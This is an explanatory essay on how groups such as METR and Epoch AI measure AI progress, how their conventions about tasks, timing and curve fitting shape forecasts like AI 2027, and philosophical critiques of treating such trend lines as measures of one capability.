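# Organizations that measure AI trends, and how their conventions shape what counts as progress

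## Who measures AI trends, and what a trend line requires

Measuring AI trends means scoring successive AI systems, or counting the resources that went into them, and plotting the results against time. Two small non-profits produce many of the best-known charts. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tracks the length of the tasks AI models can complete. Epoch AI tracks the computation developers use to train models, and also combines results from many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Forecasters extend these trend lines to estimate when AI will be able to do a given kind of work. In *Why donate?*, METR calls its research on task length "now central to forecasts" of when AI will transform society.

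AI ability has no natural unit, so anyone who charts it has to set rules. A measurement convention is a rule for measuring that its makers could reasonably have set differently. For example, if tasks are measured by how long they take people, someone has to decide whose time counts. A newcomer to a piece of software takes longer to fix it than the person who wrote it, and either person's time could be used.

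### METR and Epoch AI

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit. The team announced in September 2023 that it would leave the centre, and it took its present name that December, according to METR's *Updates*. Early on, it described its work as assessing whether cutting-edge AI "could pose catastrophic risks to society", according to EA Forum's *METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)*. METR now says that it studies AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It measured what agents can do in order to assess these risks.

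METR became known for the time horizon, which is the time humans take to complete tasks that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since kept a public chart of it. METR also reviews AI companies' reports on the risks of their own models, and it ran a randomized trial of whether AI tools speed up experienced programmers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, draws on access to company information to estimate how much AI speeds up research at one of the leading developers. A profile that The Indian Express carried in April 2026 described METR as "an obscure 30-person nonprofit" in Berkeley, California. Its staff was small, but METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

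Epoch AI started in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on hundreds of machine learning models. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, their 2022 paper on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, did well enough that they founded an organization to continue the work. In the launch post, *Announcing Epoch*, the seven founders planned to gather two decades of data, explain the trends and extrapolate them. They wanted to clarify when and how "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that would affect society as much as the industrial revolution did.

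Epoch AI now describes its purpose more neutrally, as improving public understanding of where AI is going. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, lists its main products: databases of models, chips and supercomputers; independent tests of new models; research for paying clients; and benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) such as FrontierMath, a private collection of hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned.

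Other widely read series come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models; ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks; Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company; and Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly compilation of data on AI.

### Four decisions behind every line

Anyone who draws a trend line has to decide which systems to include. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a "frontier" model as one that ranked among the top ten by training compute when it was released, so a model that performs well with little compute can be excluded. Limited staff time restricts which models METR can measure. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns readers not to treat its coverage as a complete record of the most capable models, and in mid-2026 GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 were among those missing.

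Including models that companies have not released can change the shape of a trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses METR's findings on Anthropic. He grants that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at the model called Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. He argues that this reading fails once the chart includes Anthropic's internal models.

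A second decision is which quantity to measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity although they are almost three years apart. METR's original trend of one doubling every seven months implies that the time horizon grows more than twentyfold over a period that long. Mowshowitz argues that perplexity captures only the first stage of training, and that OpenAI made most of its gains in those years at later stages. Both measures track something real, but a reader who saw only the perplexity chart would conclude that very little had changed.

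A trend line also needs a unit. METR uses human time, specifically the time that skilled contractors with little background in a task need to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the 2025 METR post that introduced the measure, also reports a check on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of real software problems whose human times exclude the time spent getting to know the code. The doubling time there was under three months instead of seven. METR suspects that excluding this time is part of the reason. Suppose that getting to know the code takes 10 minutes, and that two tasks then need 5 and 110 minutes of work. With the 10 minutes included, the tasks take 15 and 120 minutes, so the second is eight times as long as the first. Without them, it is 22 times as long. A model that advances from the first task to the second has made the same progress either way, but the measured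 gain is much larger when the 10 minutes are left out.

Finally, a trend line requires a choice of dates and a type of curve. METR reports in its post that fitting the trend only to models from 2024 and 2025, instead of all those since 2019, moves the predicted arrival of AI that can do month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier. METR also found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (which rises to infinity at a finite date). It rejects the logistic curve, which eventually levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. That is a fair reason not to fit one, but a weaker reason to expect no levelling off, because the early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential.

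### Logarithmic charts and doubling times

METR and Epoch AI usually draw their growth trends on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples rather than equal amounts added. The climb from 1 minute to 10 takes up as much room as the climb from 10 minutes to 100. Exponential growth, which means growth by the same factor every year, therefore appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means faster growth. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said her team had not expected "such a clear trend and such a straight line".

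The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double if it grows exponentially. If the quantity grows by a factor *g* each year, the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*. For fivefold growth a year, this gives 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or about 5.2 months. Conversely, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year.

Doubling times can make large differences in growth look modest. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a 2026 commentary, estimates that the time horizon grew about threefold a year before 2024 and has grown about tenfold a year since. The doubling time therefore fell from roughly seven months to 3.6. Over three years, the slower pace multiplies the horizon by about 35 and the faster pace by 1,000. The commentary predicts that the slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027.

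On a steep trend line, even a large error in the level moves the predicted dates fairly little. METR points out that if all its measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the dates would move by only around two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each. The predicted dates are more sensitive to errors in the slope. A model with a one-hour horizon needs about 7.4 doublings to reach a working month of 170 hours, which takes 52 months at the older pace and 27 at the newer one. The choice of which dates to fit can therefore shift a prediction as much as a tenfold measurement error.

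### What kind of number is on the axis

The type of scale determines whether equal steps on a chart's vertical axis represent equal changes in what is measured, but a straight line encourages readers to assume they do.

| Scale | Familiar case | What the numbers fix | Claim it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Places in a race | Order only | "Model B is better than model A" |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | Order and the size of gaps | "Models are improving faster than before" |
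| Ratio | Kelvin | Order, gaps and a true zero | "Model B is twice as good as model A" |

A runner who finishes second has the same rank whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour. A degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on the scale, but zero is set at the freezing point of water, so a day at 20 °C is not twice as hot as a day at 10 °C. In kelvins, which count from absolute zero, the two days are at 293 and 283, a difference of about 3.5%.

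The middle row of the table causes the most trouble for AI trends. If three successive models score 10, 20 and 40 on a test, the second step is twice the first, so progress seems to be speeding up. Taking the logarithm of each score gives 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6, which is steady progress. Replacing each score *x* with −1/*x* gives steps of 0.05 and then 0.025, so progress is slowing down. All three versions rank the models identically. If the test establishes only the ranking, the question of whether progress is accelerating has no answer until someone shows that equal steps in one version represent equal differences in what the test measures.

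According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's progress on the ECI since October 2025 had also been about twice as fast as before. "Twice as fast" compares two differences in score, so it requires an interval scale, on which a point represents the same amount of progress at the bottom as at the top.

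Press reports sometimes turn a trend in task length into a claim about ability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had found that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles in that time. Task length is on a ratio scale, because two hours is twice one hour, but a doubling in task length doesn't show that ability has doubled. Someone who can run for two hours is not necessarily twice as good a runner as someone who can run for one.

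METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and re-estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The resulting difficulty curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and take up the same space on METR's chart. A model's horizon could double several times within the flat range with little improvement in what the model can do.

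### One line, one kind of thing

All of these scales assume there is a single thing to measure. When Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the density of components on a chip kept doubling, he could count components each year and be fairly confident that he was counting the same sort of object. A chart of AI ability requires more trust. METR's original line starts with GPT-2, a 2019 program that predicts the next word of a text. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* says GPT-2 could barely "fumble its way through a coherent paragraph". By 2026 the line had reached agents that write and debug software for long stretches on their own.

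No existing benchmark was both easy enough for the first models and hard enough for the later ones. METR's researchers therefore combined two existing collections of longer tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, with 66 new short tasks, the shortest of which take a person about a second (Kwa, West and colleagues 2025, summarized in METR's 2025 post). GPT-2's place on the chart comes from the very short tasks and a 2026 agent's from the long ones, and only human working time connects them. Anyone who extends the resulting line is making a sameness assumption, which is that everything plotted on one trend line is of one kind.

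METR offers evidence that tasks taking people longer are generally harder for models, which would let a single ordering of tasks work for old and new models alike. In its 2025 data, the time a task took people predicted model success well. Models almost always succeeded on tasks that took people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that took more than about four hours. METR also found similar but noisier trends within subsets of the tasks.

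Tasks also had to meet certain criteria before any model attempted them. METR's page describes them as self-contained problems, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check. In other fields METR found similar exponential trends at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to spread over several orders of magnitude. In November 2026 it widened the suite. Its new capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review. One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged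 none of the results useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. It is hard to say how far along the trend line to place a model that writes excellent software but cannot design a useful test.

Drawing a trend line from a 2019 text predictor to a 2026 software agent assumes that the two have different amounts of the same thing. Has anyone argued for that assumption, or is it built without argument into the rules for choosing tasks, timing people and fitting curves?

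## How forecasters, companies and governments use the measurements

Forecasters who extend METR's or Epoch AI's trend lines adopt the sameness assumption and add choices of their own. They have to pick one of the several doubling times METR publishes and decide what level on the chart counts as the event they are forecasting. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, explains its choices when it revises its dates, so readers can estimate how much of its forecasts comes from the measurements and how much from the forecasters.

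### Three dates from one table

In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated its time horizons on a new task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling time is 196.5 days when fitted to models since 2019, 130.8 days for models since 2023 and 88.6 days for models since 2024. If the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, a forecaster predicting when a model will reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, has to project a 125-fold increase, or just under seven doublings.

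| Models fitted | Doubling time | From 16 hours to one work-year | From 16 hours to three work-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 45 months | 55 months |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 30 months | 37 months |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 20 months | 25 months |

Forecasters who extrapolate from May 2026 get a one-year time horizon in early 2028, late 2028 or early 2030, depending only on which years of data they fit. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which puts the date 24 to 37 months away. A forecaster who reported only that interval would leave out about half of the spread in the table.

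In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox advises policymakers to watch the slope of METR's curve more than its current level. Errors in the level do matter less, but METR gives three different figures for the slope, so a policymaker who follows this advice still has to decide which one to believe.

A 2,000-hour horizon wouldn't mean that an AI could work alone for a year. In METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors objects to that reading because the horizon measures human labour. The author still believes in the core results, but thinks many people overstate their precision and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

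### What AI 2027 took from METR

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. The accompanying *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

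Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extends METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. It starts at 15 minutes, the time people took on the longest tasks that Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed 80% of the time. METR had reported doubling times of 7 months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024, and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified. Lifland and Jurkovic weighed these and chose 4.5 months. They then estimated how long a task of METR's kind a superhuman coder must be able to complete. Lifland's median was 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic's median was a month and a half.

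The two requirements differ by a factor of 80, yet both forecasters' medians came out at 2027. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, Lifland's requirement would be met after about 16 doublings, or six years. But each forecaster gave a probability of 40% or more to an accelerating trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. On that trend, Lifland's requirement would be met in about three years. The doubling times (4.5 months, 4.05, 3.65 and so on) always add up to less than 45 months, so a model would pass any horizon, even 1,200 years, before the end of 2028. The required horizon therefore makes little difference to the date once a forecaster assumes this trend. METR's data gave some support for acceleration, but Lifland and Jurkovic noted that this support rested on few data points. Their other main reason was the conceptual argument that, for humans, going from one-month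 to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one day to two.

Their more elaborate method begins with RE-Bench, the collection of AI research tasks that METR had already added to its suite. They estimate when AI will reach the top of that benchmark, then add time for the remaining differences between benchmark tasks and real work, such as large codebases and vague instructions. Lifland's median estimates for these differences total about 42 months, and the largest, 18 months, again comes from extending METR's trend. He and Jurkovic described most of the other estimates as much less rigorous.

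Lifland's overall median in April 2025 was 2030, later than either method gave. A month later, after feedback, he changed the time-horizon model, and its median moved from 2027 to 2029. In December the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had, in significant part because its makers now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The largest shifts in these forecasts during 2025 therefore came from changes to the modelling.

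### The update of April 2026

The new model forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, defined as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author on *AI 2027*, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave four main reasons, some based more on new evidence than others.

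| Stated reason | What it reflects |
|---|---|
| METR's results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | New observations |
| Switch to Time Horizon 1.1 | A change in METR's yardstick |
| Current doubling time cut from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) | The forecasters' reading of METR's data |
| Required 80% horizon cut from three years to one (Kokotajlo only) | Kokotajlo's judgment of Claude Opus 4.6 |

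The project doesn't divide the shift among these reasons, but simple arithmetic gives a rough split. Suppose the 80% horizon is two hours and the doubling time stays constant. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by about 17 months, cutting the requirement from three work-years to one brings it forward by about 9, and doing both brings it forward by about 24. The project's model lets the pace change over time, so only the proportions matter here. The faster doubling time moves the date roughly twice as far as the lower requirement does. Lifland's forecast is consistent with this, since his date moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's although he made no such cut to the requirement.

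The faster doubling time also partly reflects a change in METR's tasks. That change cut METR's own figure for the period since 2024 from 109 days to 89, even though the two sets of models mostly overlapped. To that extent, the forecasters were responding to a new set of tasks, which METR considers an improvement, rather than to faster progress. They didn't adopt METR's figure of 89 days, or about 2.9 months. Kokotajlo's 4 months is closer to METR's figure for the period since 2023.

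METR's chart narrowed what Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed about, but their forecasts remained two years apart although they used the same data. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland guessed that the biggest reason for the gap, apart from the explicit parameters, was "a pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo's intuition is that extending the progress of coding agents leads to an automated coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland expects it to take longer.

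### Other anchors

The AI Futures Project has since reduced its dependence on METR's chart. In an August 2026 update, it wrote that its method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate, which can lead to vastly different predictions.

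The forecasters therefore added two other estimates of the date, one based on the revenue of the leading AI company and one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They gave uplift the most weight. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they track uplift minus one and assume that it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028.

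This method's target is easier to define, but its starting point is hard to measure. A METR study found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2. Kokotajlo treats the lowest figure as something like a lower bound, because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average uplift of 4. If his other two numbers stay the same, the automated coder is 13 months away with a present uplift of 4 and 33 months away with an uplift of 1.2.

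After the change, the forecast still depended on organizations that measure AI. Besides the METR study, the authors use Epoch AI's index, the ECI. They use it to correct the growth in uplift shown in Anthropic's surveys, because Anthropic's model Mythos Preview was above the company's long-term trend on the index. The revenue method treats revenue as an exponential function of the ECI, based on the authors' finding that revenue grew tenfold for every 15 points. The project's website now shows the ECI by default instead of the project's own measure of effective compute.

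All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. They acknowledged that their existing views might have subconsciously biased their choice of parameters, though they tried not to look at the results first. However, Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when the same few people supply the inputs to all of them.

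The authors reported that, overall, their timelines had become only slightly shorter since April. They clarified that they were now forecasting what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible, whereas earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, so the comparison with April is less exact. One reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's post, copied a figure from the project's website that gave the uplift method in Kokotajlo's forecast a median of October 2027 and a weight of 49.9%. By 24 November 2026 the AI Futures Project had not published another update to its dates.

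### Forecasts that came before the charts

Kokotajlo expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon well before METR published its chart, so the chart can't have created his short timelines. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) shows his median forecast for AGI falling from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in late 2020 and 2027 in late 2022. The project started drafting *AI 2027* in January 2024. When METR published its trend in March 2025, his median had just moved later, to 2028. By January 2026 it had slipped to the end of 2030, so the chart didn't shorten his timelines for most of its first year.

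Lifland has used METR's work more directly. In late 2024 his median moved earlier, to 2032, partly because scores on METR's RE-Bench were higher than he would have guessed. In July 2025 it moved later, to 2033, after corrections to the project's model and evidence of "downlift", presumably METR's randomized trial, in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools.

Both men had also answered questions about human-level AI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, Kokotajlo in 2018 and Lifland in 2020. Those questions predate METR and Epoch AI, so their wording could not depend on either organization's figures. In the April 2026 update, the authors also cited evidence from outside the charts. Anthropic's annualized revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and that of its coding agent, Claude Code, had passed $2.5 billion nine months after release. Some researchers at AI companies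 expected automated AI research sooner than the project did, though the authors gave this little weight. They still considered METR's trend the best single piece of evidence about when AI would automate coding.

### When the measurement defines the event

METR's chart is one way to estimate when an automated coder will arrive, but some forecasting questions are about the chart itself. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have strong records of prediction. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the survey's eighth wave, in which the organizers asked for forecasts of near-term progress on METR's time-horizon benchmark, alongside broader questions about AGI and the effect of AI on society by 2040. Whether a forecast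 of the benchmark is right depends on what METR publishes.

Forecasting questions about METR's time horizons are attractive because they will eventually have a clear answer, which is much harder to guarantee for a question about AI's effect on society. But the answer depends on METR's conventions. Suppose a question asked which model would be the first to pass a three-hour horizon. On METR's original suite, GPT-5 scored 138 minutes, and the first model in METR's table to pass was Claude Opus 4.5, at 289 minutes. On the revised suite, GPT-5 scored 214 minutes, so it would have passed about three months before Opus 4.5 came out. A question of this kind needs to specify the version of the suite, because otherwise forecasters are also predicting how METR will revise it.

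METR and the institute have also tested what people infer from such measurements. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would change, if certain hypothetical results came true. The organizers wanted to find where experts disagree most, because people can accept the same result and draw very different conclusions from it.

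METR's own staff also use time horizons to state predictions. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes one staff member's forecast of progress in software engineering through the end of 2026. When the forecast was made, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by then. A month later, the staff member felt that the forecasts were "much too conservative". The unit made it easy to see that the prediction was failing, which is an advantage over vaguer claims about AI becoming more capable.

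The people who measure AI and the people who forecast it also borrow from each other. METR notes in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that one of its researchers published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, which uses METR's data. METR and the AI Futures Project, which develops the model, have offices one floor apart. The reading list for *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a programme by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, included METR's chart, four Epoch AI pages, the AI Futures Model and the project's April update. A reader who treated all of these as separate evidence for short timelines would be counting METR's data at least twice.

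### The press, investors and politicians

Newspapers have sometimes changed a forecast's meaning while reporting it. In early 2026, several outlets presented the AI Futures Project's new dates as a delay from 2027. The project objected that 2027 had been the year it considered most likely, while the new dates were medians, by which it gave the event a 50% chance. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the median falls after the most likely year, so comparing the two exaggerates the delay. Several articles also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the website had calculated from Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later, from 2028 to the end of 2030, between April 2025 and January 2026. The April 2026 update then moved it about a year and a half earlier.

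METR's chart has attracted the most attention. In the New York Times profile reprinted by The Indian Express, the reporter describes the chart as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, and writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have "fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores". He adds that it may be only a slight exaggeration to say that the chart "is holding up the global stock market". He offers no trading data, investor surveys or company documents to support these claims. Spending on data centres could also follow from growing revenue, which investors can see without METR. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, who reanalysed METR's data, write more cautiously that the plot has "presumably" convinced many people of AI's future investment returns.

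There are also signs of political influence, though the evidence is indirect. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the chart helped win support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders, before the subject reached American front pages in the summer of 2026. They also cite a comparison with the Keeling Curve, the record of rising atmospheric carbon dioxide that helped guide climate policy. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, six weeks after his group's August update. The project now uses its model to predict how policies that limit computing power would affect the pace of AI, so METR's and Epoch AI's figures can reach lawmakers as inputs to someone else's proposal.

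Some rules depend directly on measured quantities. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold in training compute, and Anthropic has adopted one based on a twofold acceleration in AI progress. Under these rules, conventions about what to count can determine whether an obligation applies.

METR's research leaders draw different conclusions from its chart. When a reporter asked them how likely it was that an "intelligence explosion" driven by recursive self-improvement would begin in 2026, their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%.

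## The case that conventions have replaced argument

Forecasters who argue over METR's chart usually agree that its points belong on one line. Several critics object to that shared starting point more than to any particular forecast. Their objections come from different directions, but they combine into one argument:

1. Extending a trend line to future systems requires a sameness assumption. Everything on the line, including cases nobody has observed yet, has to be of one kind.
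2. The makers of the published series build that assumption into their rules when they choose tasks, decide whose time counts and pick a curve.
3. Forecasters, journalists and officials adopt the series without arguing for the assumption.
4. Therefore, for people who rely on these charts, convention is settling which systems and achievements count as the same kind of thing, and argument is not.

The conclusion concerns how people settled the question, so it could be true even if every forecast drawn from the charts came true.

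### Why predictions depend on grouping

The philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented word to show that evidence alone doesn't fix a prediction. An emerald is "grue" if someone examines it before 2030 and finds it green, or if nobody examines it before 2030 and it is blue. If every emerald examined so far is green, then every one is also grue. Someone who extends the "green" pattern expects the first emerald examined in 2030 to be green, while someone who extends the "grue" pattern expects it to be blue. They have the same evidence and reason in the same way, but they group the emeralds differently.

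Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better entrenched, because people have used it in far more predictions. *Natural Kinds and Projectible Predicates* quotes his suggestion that entrenchment might help distinguish "genuine" kinds from merely "artificial" ones. W. V. Quine (1969) wrote that a description supports prediction if it is true of all and only the things of a kind, and that green emeralds are a kind because they resemble one another. But he conceded the "dubious scientific standing of a general notion of similarity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* describes the underlying problem as telling kinds that exist in nature from conventional ones, whose boundaries people fix.

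METR's chart raises the same problem without any invented words. When a model completes a two-hour task from METR's suite, its success can be described broadly, as completing a two-hour task, or narrowly, as completing a two-hour task that is self-contained and that a program can mark. Every success on the chart fits both kinds of description. If an employer wants to hand over a two-hour job with vague instructions and no answer key, someone who generalizes from the broad description would expect the model to manage it, but the narrow description gives no basis for a prediction.

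More data of the same sort wouldn't decide between them. Elliott Sober rejected Goodman's view that observations support lawlike generalizations but not accidental ones, and restated the puzzle in terms of probability. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both make it certain that any emerald examined before 2030 will be green. By Bayes' theorem, the observations therefore leave the odds between them where they started:

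P(all green | observations) / P(all grue | observations) = P(all green) / P(all grue)

Suppose someone starts out thinking that "all emeralds are green" is a thousand times more likely than "all emeralds are grue", where "grue" means green if first examined before some future date and blue otherwise. After seeing a million green emeralds before that date, they should still think it a thousand times more likely, because both hypotheses predict the same observations. Their preference for "green" comes entirely from what they already know about minerals. In the same way, a longer run of successes on checkable software tasks can't show that those tasks represent work in general. A forecaster who thinks they do needs some other reason.

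This makes the first premise hard to deny, but it applies to every extrapolation in every science. The complaint about AI depends on whether the people who make and use the charts have given the other reason.

### From a score to what people care about

Gregory Lewis, who wrote *General capability* (August 2026) as a contractor for the research organization Forethought, argues that there is no good measure to put on the vertical axis of a graph of AI capability. He notes that a claim about capability based on a test score requires two inferences, one from the score to the trait being tested and another from that trait to what people care about.

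Both steps can be loose if the claim is only about order, but they have to be almost exact if it is about size. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4. But we can't conclude from the scores that the first pupil is 50% better, or that the gap between them is twice the gap between the second pupil and a third who got 3.

Differences in a measurement sometimes match differences in the ability it is meant to capture. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because a sprint time is very nearly what people mean by speed. Lewis contrasts this with football, where a stopwatch measures a player's running speed precisely, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football. Ball control adds another problem, because scores on a ball-skills test may not even rise in proportion to the skill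 itself.

How closely an AI system's score reflects what people care about also depends on the job. Lewis suggests that an autopilot might be useless until it eliminates the last fraction of a percent of its errors, whereas a system that made scientific breakthroughs would be transformative at almost any success rate. On that view, a rise from 0% to 1% would be worth nothing for the autopilot and a great deal for the scientific system, though a benchmark would record the same gain for both.

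### One picture with two axes

On a linear axis, METR's time horizons curve upwards, while Epoch AI's index, the ECI, climbs in a nearly straight line. Someone might expect an imminent explosion after seeing the first chart, but steady improvement after seeing the second. Lewis argues that the two charts are essentially the same with a transformed vertical axis, because the logarithm of a model's time horizon tracks its ECI score fairly well.

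A time horizon that doubles at a steady rate accelerates when measured in hours but rises evenly when measured in doublings. Whether progress is accelerating depends on which measure is proportional to capability, and the results can't determine that.

Lewis tests the measurement of capability in hours by taking it literally. By the figures he uses, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability is proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute gain between them was a greater advance than everything from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5. He admits that this may be a "cheap shot". Opus 4.6 was above the trend, the uncertainty at that length is large, and on the 80% horizon the gain was only 40% as large as everything before it. But any exponential gives results like this, because growth over slightly more than one doubling time always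 exceeds all earlier growth.

This doesn't show that the straight line is correct. Lewis thinks the ECI's steps also depend on its makers' modelling assumptions, so he doesn't offer it as the true scale. He also considers the more radical possibility that there is no true scale, only various measures and ways of converting between them. The question of which measure best reflects "AI capability" would then have no answer.

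Lewis stops short of accepting that all measures are equally conventional, because then no definition of a quality could be a bad one. It would clearly be wrong to define musicianship as how fast someone can play the notes, or to measure a happy childhood by the price of the birthday presents. People can even compare some gaps, such as saying that the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is, although nobody can say how many times further. Lewis thinks "AI capability" is a similarly vague idea, clear enough to rule out some measures but not to determine what counts as equal steps on an axis.

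The critics' argument depends on his not going further and denying that anything exists beyond the measures. If nothing existed beyond them, there would be no fact about whether GPT-2 and a 2026 agent have different amounts of the same thing. Only convention could settle the question, and there would have been no argument for it to replace.

### How a chart wins agreement

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin blames the users of METR's chart as well as its makers. He argues that the chart has such serious flaws, including in how METR timed people, that it is hard to say what it establishes. He thinks it won over even experts because it gave "a sheen of rigor to a widely accepted narrative". To show its reach, he cites Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, who wrote in 2025 that the benchmark was many people's first introduction to the case that AI will matter greatly. He also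 quotes the AI Futures Project, which called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

Witkin also points out that METR published a chart from the same study showing that models did much worse on the tasks METR rated messiest, and so most like real work. He thinks there was a strong case for making that chart the headline, and that METR's work would have had far less impact if it had done so. This is his best evidence that one choice about presentation shaped what many people took AI progress to be.

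His examples show that the chart spread widely, but not why people believed it. "The best benchmark currently available" can still be a weak one, and the AI Futures Project later said that its method of extrapolating from it had "huge weaknesses". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected AGI soon for years, moved his forecast later during most of the chart's first year, which would be odd if experts had welcomed the chart mainly because it confirmed what they already thought.

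In the comments under Witkin's article in Transformer, a reader objected that the chart plainly contains some information and asked how much it should change someone's views. Witkin replied that "the proper update is zero", because the study has too many problems to separate the signal from the noise. He agreed that the chart is decent evidence that AI is improving at software engineering, which he thinks no one still doubts. So he accepts the direction of the trend but rejects any estimate of its speed. Lewis, who objects to the scales rather than the samples, reaches much the same conclusion.

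### Who sets the tests

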